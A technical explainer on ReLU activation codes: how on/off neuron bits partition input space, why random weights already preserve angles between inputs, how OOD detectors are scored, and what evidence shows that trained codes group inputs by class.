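# On/off neuron patterns as signals of content and anomaly in neural networks

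## How a network turns an input into a string of bits

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons, and training adjusts their settings using examples. In networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, each neuron computes a number and outputs it if it is positive, or outputs zero otherwise. A neuron is on for a given input if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. Writing 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off gives a string of bits called the input's activation code. Papers also call it an activation pattern, neural code or bit vector.

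Researchers have used these codes to group images by class, flag inputs unlike the training data, catch manipulated inputs, detect toxic text inside a language model, and diagnose how training is going. These results may not show that the codes carry meaning, because the on/off bits of a network with random weights also preserve much of the geometry of the data. A code could therefore separate two classes of image even if training had contributed nothing. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing exactly what a code records and what it leaves out.

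### From neuron to code

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is its pre-activation, z. The ReLU outputs max(z, 0). A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same list as input, and their outputs form the input to the next layer. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) explains that the inputs at which a first-layer neuron's pre-activation equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if each input has two numbers and a hyperplane if it has more. The neuron is on for inputs on one side of this boundary and off for inputs on the other.

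*ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (Liu, Cole and colleagues, 2023) defines the code used here. A neuron's bit is 1 if its pre-activation is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The bits of one layer form that layer's code, and stacking the codes of all hidden layers (those between input and output) gives the code of the whole network.

For example, a small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three neurons with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 1. Its output is the sum of the three ReLUs.

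| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations | Code | Function the network computes there | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 111 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 1 | 1.8 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3, 0.4, −0.3 | 110 | x1 + x2 | 0.7 |
| (−0.5, 2) | −0.5, 2, 0.5 | 011 | x1 + 2x2 − 1 | 2.5 |
| (8, 6) | 8, 6, 13 | 111 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 1 | 27 |

The fourth column follows from the third because a neuron that is off adds nothing to the sum. For (0.3, 0.4), the third neuron is off, which leaves x1 + x2. For (−0.5, 2), the first neuron is off, which leaves x2 + (x1 + x2 − 1).

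The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Once the code is known, each ReLU does nothing more than multiply its pre-activation by 1 or by 0, and a layer's ReLUs amount to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D with the bits on its diagonal. With one hidden layer (weights W1, biases b1) and an output layer (weights W2, biases b2), the network computes W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2. Collecting terms gives

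f(x) = A_c x + b_c, where A_c = W2 D W1 and b_c = W2 D b1 + b2.

This is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and the subscript c shows that it depends on the code. Deeper networks have one such mask between each pair of consecutive weight matrices, and the resulting function is still affine. In the example, W1 has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Code 110 keeps the first two rows, which gives A_c = (1, 1), and code 111 keeps all three, which gives A_c = (2, 2).

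The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. Here 111 is at distance 1 from both 110 and 011, which are at distance 2 from each other. Hamming distance can be only loosely related to the distance between inputs, as the last row of the table shows. The points (0.8, 0.6) and (8, 6) are 9 units apart and have the same code, while (0.8, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4) are about 0.54 apart and have different codes. This is because a code records which side of each boundary an input falls on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

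An input's scale can still affect its code. Shrinking (0.8, 0.6) to (0.08, 0.06) switches the third neuron off because that neuron has a bias of −1. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number could not flip any bit. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) note in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that the regions of a bias-free network are cones, which extend outward from the origin. The code of such a network depends only on the input's direction, as it does in random-hyperplane hashing, which estimates the angle between two inputs from the signs of random projections.

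### Regions of input space

The three boundaries in the example are the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions, one for each string that occurs. The eighth string, 001, cannot occur because x1 and x2 would both have to be zero or less but sum to more than 1. In *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, Joyce and Verschelde (2025) start from a chosen string of bits and derive the inequalities that bound its region, which may be empty.

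A layer's spline partition is the division of its input space by its neurons' on/off boundaries. The name comes from approximation theory. *SplineCam* (2023) defines a spline as a function that follows one polynomial on each region of its input space, with conditions on how neighbouring pieces join. A ReLU network is the simplest kind, with affine pieces that only have to meet without a jump.

A second layer subdivides the first layer's pieces, and its boundaries bend. Suppose the pre-activation of a second-layer neuron in the example is the sum of the three ReLUs minus 1.5. Inside region 111, the neuron's boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1.25. Where that line crosses x1 = 0, the first neuron switches off and the boundary continues at a shallower slope, as x1 + 2x2 = 2.5. At (−0.5, 1.5), the third neuron also switches off and the boundary becomes the horizontal line x2 = 1.5. Balestriero and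 colleagues call this bending "folding", and in a deep network it happens wherever a boundary crosses one from an earlier layer.

All inputs that share a full code make up an activation region. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. Every activation region lies inside a linear region, but Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, point out that a linear region may contain several activation regions. In the three-neuron network, the two kinds of region coincide because the seven codes give seven different functions. If we add a fourth neuron with pre-activation 1 − x1 − x2, the negative of the third neuron's, and subtract its ReLU from the output, crossing the line x1 + x2 = 1 switches one of these two neurons on and the other off. This changes two bits of the code, but the function stays the same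 because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use and traced some minor errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. Their example network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has seven codes, two of which occur only on thin slices of the plane, but it computes only three affine functions. Codes 001001 and 101001 differ only in the first neuron, and both give the output −y because that neuron feeds a single second-layer neuron, which is off in both cases.

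*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that for generic weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the number of activation regions is usually close to the number of linear regions. Methods that use codes as features work with activation regions in any case. The exceptions show that a bit can flip without affecting the output, and Hamming distance counts that bit like any other.

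Hanin and Rolnick also quote the classical formula for the number of pieces into which m hyperplanes in general position cut an n-dimensional space. For three lines in a plane it gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as above. When there are no more neurons than inputs it gives 2^m, so every possible string occurs somewhere. A layer of 500 neurons whose input is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit therefore has about 3 × 10^150 possible strings. Real digits occupy a tiny part of the input space, but a method that needs two of them to match in all 500 bits may still rarely find a match.

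### Convolutional channels

A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, slides a small filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. A convolutional layer is an ordinary layer whose weight matrix must follow a repeating pattern, so the argument above still applies, but each channel supplies one bit per position. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid therefore has a code of 65,536 bits.

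Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) state the general result in *From Hard to Soft* that layers combining convolution with ReLU or pooling are all piecewise affine, with or without skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's input). Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the ReLU bits alone no longer determine the affine function, which also depends on which value was largest. Reducing a whole channel to one bit, for instance by recording whether its average passes a threshold, loses more information. The shorter code may well be easier to interpret, but inputs that share it may have different affine functions.

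### Smooth gates in language models

Most current language models do not use ReLU. They are transformers, which alternate attention (the step that moves information between words) with blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted gated design for these blocks is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u. SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at g = 0.

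The usual way to get a bit from such a neuron is to record the sign of g. The threshold at zero is a convention, since SiLU changes smoothly there. SiLU(0.1) is about 0.05 and SiLU(−0.1) is about −0.05, although the two gates receive opposite bits. At g = −1 the function still returns −0.27, where a ReLU would return zero. A sharpness coefficient, which multiplies g inside the sigmoid, controls how closely the gate resembles a switch. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that the gate behaves like a ReLU when this coefficient is large enough. With a coefficient of 10, the output at g = −1 shrinks to about −0.00005. But the standard gate has a coefficient of 1, as *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) confirms.

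Balestriero and Baraniuk extend the region picture to the SiLU. They treat a ReLU as a hard decision about which region an input belongs to, and show that replacing this decision with a probability turns the ReLU into the SiLU. The sigmoid of g is then the probability that the neuron is on. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023), Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar build on this and call the piecewise-affine formula an exact description of a language model's MLP.

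That is true only in a narrow sense, because the formula is exact only if one keeps the probabilities, which are 0.52 and 0.48 for gates of 0.1 and −0.1. Rounding them to the bits of a code makes it inexact. The probabilistic argument also covers only a neuron that multiplies a value by its own sigmoid, whereas SwiGLU multiplies the result by a second value, u. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) shows that this product matters even with a perfectly hard gate. If the gate in the two-input example were x1 and u were x2, an open gate would contribute x1 × x2, which is quadratic. The sign code of a SwiGLU layer therefore divides the layer's inputs by the state of their gates, but the function is curved within each cell, so the cells are not linear regions.

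A gated neuron's bit can be taken from the sign of its gate or the sign of its activation, and the two can differ. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, observe that an open gate with a negative u produces a negative activation, and that a weakly negative gate with a negative u produces a positive one. An "off" neuron can also still produce an output. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that, in experiments on a selected group of neurons, inverting the sign of the negative outputs did more harm than deleting them. Deleting the positive side of the same neurons did more damage than deleting the negative side, which gives some support to treating the gate's sign as the primary signal.

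### How researchers score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or class absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a network that learned only handwritten digits. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a text is toxic, from a network's internal features. Those features can be the bits of a code or statistics computed from those bits.

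Detectors usually output a score rather than a verdict. Suppose the score is the Hamming distance from an input's code to the nearest code seen in training, so that a high score suggests an OOD input. Twenty normal inputs and four OOD inputs receive these scores:

- normal: ten score 1, nine score 3, and one scores 9
- OOD: 2, 5, 6 and 10

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case, here an OOD input, above a random negative one. The four OOD inputs and twenty normal inputs form 80 pairs. The OOD input with score 2 ranks above ten of the normal inputs, those with scores 5 and 6 rank above nineteen each, and the one with score 10 ranks above all twenty. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 68 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 85%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would reach 100%.

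FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. FPR stands for false positive rate, and here "positive" means normal, the reverse of the convention just used for AUROC. Accepting scores up to 3 lets in 19 of the 20 normal inputs and one of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%.

A few odd-looking normal inputs can raise FPR95 sharply while barely changing AUROC. If one of the normal inputs with score 3 had scored 9 instead, the threshold would have to rise to 9 to accept at least 95% of normal inputs, and three of the four OOD inputs would also be accepted. FPR95 would rise to 75%, while AUROC would fall only to 82.5%.

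### Whole codes and summaries

Methods that use activation codes follow two broad strategies. One keeps the whole code and compares codes by distance. Liu and colleagues justify this by observing that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one bit, so the Hamming distance between two inputs' codes approximates the number of boundaries crossed in going from one input's region to the other's. (The one-bit rule fails where two neurons share a boundary, as in the four-neuron variant above.) They then computed Hamming distances between the codes of points sampled from a shape, and could detect topological features of the shape, such as holes, from these distances alone. The networks had been trained for purposes unrelated to topology. The result supports using codes as a record of where inputs lie relative to one another, but it is not evidence that the bits stand for anything the networks had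 learned.

The other strategy reduces the code to a few statistics, such as the fraction of neurons that are on. This takes little compute and gives a short list of features however wide the layer is, but it can lose much of the information in the code. In the three-neuron example, codes 110 and 011 both have two thirds of their neurons on, though they are the furthest apart of the three codes in the table. Some methods add the distance from the input to the nearest boundary, which Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar include among the seven numbers they compute for each layer of a language model. This distance is not part of the code, and it recovers some of the magnitude that the bits discard. It is about 0.28 for (0.8, 0.6) and 6 for (8, 6), two inputs that have the same code.

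## What sign bits preserve even when the weights are random

A layer with random weights tends to give similar codes to inputs that point in similar directions, because such inputs tend to fall on the same side of any flat boundary. A short calculation predicts how similar the codes will be. Showing that a trained network's codes carry learned meaning therefore requires evidence beyond what this calculation predicts.

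### One random neuron

A neuron with no bias switches between on and off at a hyperplane through the origin. If its weights are drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero, the hyperplane's orientation is random. The probability that it separates two input vectors u and v, so that the neuron is on for one and off for the other, is then θ/π, where θ is the angle between the vectors in radians.

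The proof uses the plane that contains u and v. The neuron's bits for the two vectors depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in this plane. The Gaussian distribution of the weights is the same in every direction, so that part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The neuron's boundary meets the plane in a line perpendicular to that part, so the line is equally likely to have any orientation within half a turn, or π radians. The line separates u from v exactly when it passes through the wedge between them, which spans θ of those π radians. Vectors 60 degrees apart therefore get different bits from one random neuron in three on average, and vectors at right angles from one in two.

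Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, proved that a random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors with probability proportional to the angle between them. They proved this lemma while studying how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, used it to build the random-hyperplane hash. The hash joins t bits, each recording which side of a random hyperplane a vector falls on, so the Hamming distance between two hashes estimates the angle between their vectors. A layer of bias-free ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights produces exactly such a string of bits as its activation code.

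### From one bit to a whole code

If the neurons' weights are independent, the Hamming distance between two codes has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ/π. The distance has mean nθ/π and standard deviation √(n(θ/π)(1 − θ/π)).

With 300 random neurons, the codes of two vectors 60 degrees apart differ in about 100 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2. At 90 degrees, they differ in about 150 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.7. Suppose one image is 60 degrees from a reference image and another is 90 degrees from it. The same neurons produce both distances, so the errors may be correlated, but the standard deviation of the difference between the distances is at most 8.2 + 8.7, or about 17. The expected difference of 50 bits is about three times that, so a random layer will almost always place the first image closer to the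 reference. If images of shoes are typically 60 degrees from one another and 90 degrees from images of shirts, the codes of an untrained layer will group the shoes together.

Single neurons can look meaningful for the same reason. If two classes form tight clusters 60 degrees apart, about 100 of the 300 random neurons will look class-selective, because they will be on for nearly all of one class and off for nearly all of the other.

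Multiplying the Hamming distance by 180/n gives an estimate of the angle in degrees. For a true angle of 60 degrees, the standard error is 4.9 degrees with 300 neurons and 2.4 degrees with 1,200. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the error, but the estimate is still of the same angle.

A data set contains many pairs of points, and the distance estimates for some of them could be poor by chance. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) proved that enough random hyperplanes give nearly the right distance for every pair in a set at once. The number required grows with the square of the set's Gaussian mean width, which is its average extent along random directions. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) applied this result to network layers. For data made of L Gaussian clusters of dimension k,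 the mean width is of order √(k + log L), so the number of neurons required depends on the complexity of the data rather than the number of pixels in each image.

The guarantee for all pairs is much weaker than the one for a single pair. In the version that Giryes and colleagues use, the bound on the largest error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of neurons, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many neurons. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) restates the result with a bound on the probability of failure, 2exp(−cδ²n), where δ is the permitted error and c is a constant. All these versions apply to vectors of equal length, since a bias-free layer's code does not depend on vector length.

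### Random bits as a kernel

A probe can give each bit its own weight, so it may succeed where a plain count of differing bits fails. Random bits can support probes too. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, studied this through kernels, which are functions that score the similarity of two inputs. A support vector machine is a classifier that can work from such scores alone. Their order-0 arc-cosine kernel is

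k₀ = 1 − θ/π,

which is the expected fraction of bits on which two random codes agree. It follows from the probability that a random neuron is on for both inputs, (π − θ)/2π. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) derives that probability from the overlap of two half-circles, each containing the weight directions that switch the neuron on for one input. The neuron is off for both inputs with the same probability, and adding the two gives k₀. A linear classifier trained on a very wide random code therefore has access to the same similarities as a support vector machine with this kernel.

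Cho and Saul tested arc-cosine kernels on two tasks harder than sorting tight clusters. The first was to decide whether a rectangle in an image was wider than it was tall. Support vector machines with these kernels had error rates of 22.4% to 25.6%, compared with 22.5% for a trained deep network and 24.0% for a support vector machine with a standard kernel. The second was to decide whether a white region was convex. Here the arc-cosine kernels had error rates of 17.2% to 20.5%, compared with 18.6% for the deep network and 19.1% for the standard kernel. The ranges cover kernels of orders 0, 1 and 2 and up to six layers, so they do not isolate the contribution of on/off bits. But the kernels contain no trained neurons, and training affected only the classifier on top, as it does when someone fits a probe to a random code.

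### Angles through random layers

The second layer of a network receives the first layer's outputs, so its code depends on the angle between those outputs. For two vectors of length 1 and a random neuron, the average squared ReLU output is 1/2, because the ReLU removes the negative half of a symmetric distribution. The average product of the neuron's outputs for the two vectors is [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/2π. In a wide layer, the cosine of the new angle θ′ is the second average divided by the first:

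cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

This is Cho and Saul's order-1 kernel for vectors of length 1. At 90 degrees the cosine term vanishes and leaves 1/π, or about 0.318, which is the cosine of 71.4 degrees. At 60 degrees the formula gives 0.609, or 52.5 degrees. Even opposite vectors end up only 90 degrees apart, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the expected codes of a deep random network with 300 bits per layer:

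| Layer | Angles between the layer's inputs | Expected Hamming distances | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° and 60° | 150 and 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 71.4° and 52.5° | 119 and 87 | 32 |
| 3 | 60.4° and 46.9° | 101 and 78 | 23 |
| 4 | 52.8° and 42.4° | 88 and 71 | 17 |

The standard deviations hardly change (7.9 and 7.4 in the fourth layer), so the gap falls from about six standard deviations to a little over two. Stacking random layers keeps the order of the angles but shrinks the differences between them. Codes that grow more alike in deeper layers are therefore not evidence that a network has learned to treat its inputs alike.

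The formula assumes very wide layers. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derived a correction for layers of finite width n. For small angles, ln(sin²θ) falls by roughly 2θ/(3π) + 2/n per layer. With 256 neurons, the width term exceeds the angle term only when the angle is below about 2 degrees, so it makes little difference to the table. In very deep networks, it makes the angle shrink exponentially with depth instead of in proportion to 1/depth. Their simulations of 5,000 random networks agreed with the corrected formula. Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures on three image data sets for one pass through the data. Architectures with a small predicted final angle before training tended to be less accurate afterwards, so the initial geometry seems to affect training too.

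### Does a random network help to separate classes?

Giryes and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the angle formula holds approximately for all pairs in a data set at once. They also argued that if members of a class lie at small angles to one another and different classes lie at large angles, a random ReLU layer brings members of the same class together more than members of different classes. They called such networks "a universal system that separates any data" of low dimension by angle.

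That conclusion rests on a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019) corrected in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*. For vectors of length 1 at an angle θ to each other, the expected squared distance after a random layer is half the squared distance before it, minus ψ, where ψ = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π and grows with θ. Giryes and colleagues had plus ψ. Vectors at right angles, for example, have a squared distance of 2 before the layer. Afterwards each has a squared length of 1/2 and the cosine between them is 1/π, so their squared distance is 1 − 1/π, or 0.68. The corrected formula also gives 0.68, while the original formula gives 1.32.

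With the sign corrected, the layer reduces squared distance to 34% of the original at 90 degrees, 39% at 60 degrees, and nearly 50% at very small angles. It therefore shrinks distances proportionally more for pairs at large angles, which is the opposite of what a classifier needs. A random network can preserve a separation already in the data but does not improve it. The theorems about angles and sign bits still hold after the correction.

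Giryes and colleagues also compared random networks with trained ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they measured distances between images at the input and after the last convolutional layer. For randomly chosen pairs, training changed the distribution of distances only slightly. It had a clearer effect at the edges of classes, where it moved an image closer to the most distant member of its own class and farther from the nearest member of another class. This effect grew as training continued, and was smaller for the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose classes are already well separated at the input.

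These measurements were of real-valued outputs, not codes, but they suggest where to look for an effect of training. An average over all pairs could make a trained network look almost random even if it handled the hard cases much better. Comparisons of codes should probably report the closest pairs from different classes separately.

### Where trained networks break the assumptions

The θ/π rule assumes that weights point in random directions, that biases are zero, and that the neurons are numerous and independent. Training can violate all of these assumptions, most importantly the one about direction. If two classes lie 10 degrees apart, 300 random neurons will give them codes that differ in about 17 bits. Training could turn every neuron's boundary so that it passes between the two classes, and the codes would then differ in all 300 bits. Such a large departure from the θ/π rule would be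 good evidence that training had shaped the code.

Biases are a weaker objection to the random explanation because random biases also preserve geometry. *Causal Effect Estimation Using Random Hyperplane Tessellations* (2024) describes an extension that shifts each hyperplane by a random amount. A shifted hyperplane is more likely to separate two points if they are far apart, so Hamming distance tracks ordinary distance and not just angle. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) studies an intermediate case in which the weights stay random and training adjusts only the biases, which can shift the boundaries but not rotate them.

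Biases also change how often neurons are on. The arc-cosine kernels describe layers in which half the neurons are on, as *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out. If negative biases leave each neuron on for only 10% of inputs of a given length, vectors at right angles differ in 18% of their bits (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) instead of 50%. For a fair comparison, the neurons in a random layer should therefore be on as often as those in the trained layer. The random layer should also receive inputs processed the same way, because angles depend on where the origin is. Images with no negative pixel values are at most 90 degrees apart, but subtracting the average image can make the angle between them much larger.

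Dependence between neurons makes codes noisier than their length suggests. Suppose two inputs are 60 degrees apart, and whether one neuron separates them has a correlation of 0.05 with whether any other neuron does. The standard deviation of the Hamming distance over 300 neurons then rises from 8.2, the value for independent neurons, to about 33. Even an unlimited number of these correlated neurons would carry no more information about the angle than 20 independent ones. Such dependence is obvious in convolutional layers, where neighbouring positions in a channel apply the same filter to overlapping patches of the image.

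Deep networks can also give similar codes to inputs that are far apart. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes this as "space folding" and cites cases where the Hamming distance from a starting point fell as the Euclidean distance grew. This cannot happen along a straight path in a single layer, because the path crosses each hyperplane at most once. The paper interprets folding as a sign that codes contain invariances useful for the task. That may be right, but boundaries also bend in random deep networks, so a straight path can cross the same boundary twice even without training. Testing the paper's interpretation would require checking whether folding brings together inputs of the same class more often than it would in a random network of the same shape.

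### What the random explanation predicts

Activation codes may separate groups of inputs only because the groups already differ in angle, or in distance if the layer has biases. The code would then be a rough copy of the geometry of the layer's inputs. This can be tested, because if it is true, a random layer of the same width, given the same inputs, should separate the groups nearly as well as the trained one.

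The result depends on what "the same inputs" means. If random neurons replace only the tenth layer of a trained network, they still receive features shaped by nine trained layers. If they did as well as the trained neurons, that would show that the tenth layer's own boundaries add little, but the features entering it might still be highly meaningful. Testing whether training contributed anything at all requires randomising the whole network and starting from the raw data. He, Lei and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* that untrained networks gave almost every MNIST digit its own code, but that these codes sorted the digits into classes poorly, which counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis.

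Varying the width is another way to test whether the code only estimates angles. If it does, extra neurons can help only by reducing noise, so accuracy should rise quickly at first and then level off near that of a classifier that uses the exact angles. If a trained code performs clearly better than that classifier on the same inputs, noise reduction cannot be the reason. In a random network, classes should also become harder to tell apart in later layers of equal width, the opposite of what one would hope for in a trained classifier.

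Random codes without biases should fail completely on some data sets. Giryes and colleagues mention one in which the two classes are concentric spheres. If the spheres are centred on the origin, every point on the inner sphere has a counterpart on the outer one in the same direction, and a bias-free network gives both points the same code however many neurons it has.

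## Do inputs of the same class share a code?

Two images of the same class almost never have exactly the same activation code unless the code is very short, but their codes tend to differ in fewer bits than the codes of images from different classes. He and colleagues measured both tendencies in networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared the code to a hash, a string computed from an item so that a database can find it quickly. Few experiments compare trained networks with untrained ones well, which is necessary to tell whether the grouping by class comes from training or from the images themselves.

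### How often inputs share a code

He and colleagues define the redundancy ratio of n inputs with m different codes as (n − m)/n. It is 0 if every input has its own code and close to 1 if a few codes cover nearly all the inputs. For example, six images with codes A, A, B, B, C and D have a ratio of (6 − 4)/6, or one third. They also describe the ratio as the proportion of inputs that share a code with others, but that is a different quantity, equal to two thirds in this example.

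The ratio falls sharply as the number of neurons grows. A hidden layer of three neurons can produce at most eight codes for the 60,000 MNIST training images, so its ratio is above 0.999. Across 115 networks with one hidden layer of 3 to 100 neurons, the ratio fell from nearly 1 to almost 0, and it was also almost 0 in much larger convolutional networks. When the ratio is near 0, a new image will usually have a code that no training image had, so any information about class must lie in the distances between codes or in particular bits that are on more often for some classes than for others.

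He and colleagues looked for this information by measuring categorisation accuracy, which is the accuracy of a simple algorithm that sees only the codes. They used three algorithms. K-nearest neighbours (K-NN) gives an input the most common class among the K labelled codes closest to it. Logistic regression learns a weight for each bit. K-means divides the codes into K clusters without using labels, and the researchers then chose the labels for the clusters that gave the highest accuracy. With K set to ten, the results on MNIST were:

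| Network | K-NN | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

The paper does not specify whether these figures are for training or test images. An accuracy of 99.95% would mean only five errors in 10,000 test images, so the K-means column may well describe training images.

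DenseNet-28 shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. K-NN works as long as an image's nearest neighbours share its class, even if the class forms several separate clumps. K-means has ten clusters for ten digits. If it splits one digit between two clusters, two other digits have to share one, and every image of one of those digits gets the wrong label. Each such merger lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so three would reduce it to roughly 70%. Most of this DenseNet's layers also had only 3 or 12 channels, while the other networks had 32 or more, but the paper does not test whether that was the cause.

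### Unique codes without training

Codes can be unique without training. The untrained networks of He and colleagues also had almost no shared codes, even though their codes sorted digits poorly. This follows from the θ/π rule, by which two images 60 degrees apart get the same bit from a random neuron with probability 2/3. They therefore get the same 50 bits with probability (2/3)^50, or less than one in 600 million. So a redundancy ratio near zero is not evidence that a code carries meaning.

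By contrast, when the researchers fed trained networks random points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8. They suggest that training makes regions near the data smaller but changes distant regions little.

Differences in scale could also produce this result. The paper treats the random points and the digits as comparable in scale because the digits' pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But a point in the ball has length at most 1, while a digit with 100 white pixels has length 10. The biases therefore have about ten times as much influence on the random points, and could keep most neurons on or off whatever a point's direction from the origin. Without biases, random boundaries would have given nearly all these points separate codes, because random directions in 784 dimensions are almost at right angles. Rescaling the random points to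 the length of real digits would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What training adds

Categorisation accuracy rose throughout training in the experiments of He and colleagues, which covered 810 networks. This suggests that codes do not merely copy the geometry of the raw images, since training should then make little difference to how well they separate classes. Accuracy also rose with the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, K-NN accuracy on test images rose from 10%, which is chance, to 45%. Some of that gain may have come from having more labelled codes to search, but K-means, which forms its clusters without labels, also improved from 20% to 40%.

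Other trends in the paper fit either explanation. Widening the hidden layer on MNIST raised K-means accuracy from about 25% to about 70%, and K-NN and logistic regression to above 90%. Extra random neurons would also have raised accuracy, by making the distances between codes less noisy. Giving random labels to 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images made categorisation somewhat worse. The paper infers that the structure of the images can drive the organisation of the codes. But most labels were still correct, so the networks could still learn the classes from them. Shuffling all the labels would be a more decisive test.

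The trend across layers is harder to explain without the effect of training. In networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer gave almost every image its own code but categorised images poorly. In later layers, more images shared a code and accuracy improved. The last layer's code categorised images about as accurately as the whole network's code. Random layers would also have made codes more alike with depth, but they would have made classes harder to separate.

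*Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) had already compared codes from trained and untrained networks by plotting the codes of MNIST test images with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. After training, codes from the last of three hidden layers formed ten clear clusters. Before training, they showed no visible structure, though codes from the first hidden layer showed some. One would expect this difference between layers if random neurons preserve the geometry of the pixels and successive random layers weaken it.

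Some images of 4s that the network misclassified as 9s had codes that clustered with those of the 9s, so these codes reflected the network's decision rather than the correct class.

On MNIST, a ReLU network made 161 errors on the 10,000 test images, and K-NN on its codes made 158. That leaves only a modest gain to attribute to training, because K-NN on raw MNIST pixels is already about 97% accurate. CIFAR-10 is a better test, because there K-NN on raw pixels is only about 40% accurate. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, Srivastava and colleagues used maxout networks. These arrange neurons in small groups and pass on only the largest value in each group, so a bit records whether a neuron won its group instead of whether it was positive. The error rates were:

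| Data set | Network's own output | K-NN on activations | K-NN on pre-activations | K-NN on bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 9.63% | 10.11% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.49% | 37.54% | 41.37% | 43.63% |

An error rate of 11% is far too low for a code that only copies the pixel geometry, so training must have contributed most of the class structure. But the bits did slightly worse than the pre-activations they came from. This is what one would expect if training arranged the layer's values by class and the code roughly copied their geometry. The results give no evidence that the bits contain class information that the values lack.

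The bits are practical because they take up little space. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that 4,096-bit codes for the whole ImageNet training set, over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, fit in about half a gigabyte. When they used the codes to retrieve images of the same class, the mean average precision (a score for how highly a search ranks relevant results) was 58.3 over the top five results. DiffHash, a method trained specifically to give images of the same class similar hashes, scored 61.0.

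### Reusing the bits of a trained network

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, tested the bits using two networks of the same shape. The first supplied only its on/off bits for each image. The second multiplied each of its pre-activations by the matching bit from the first, and learned new weights from a random start. Any difference between runs using bits from a trained first network and runs using bits from an untrained one therefore comes from the bits alone.

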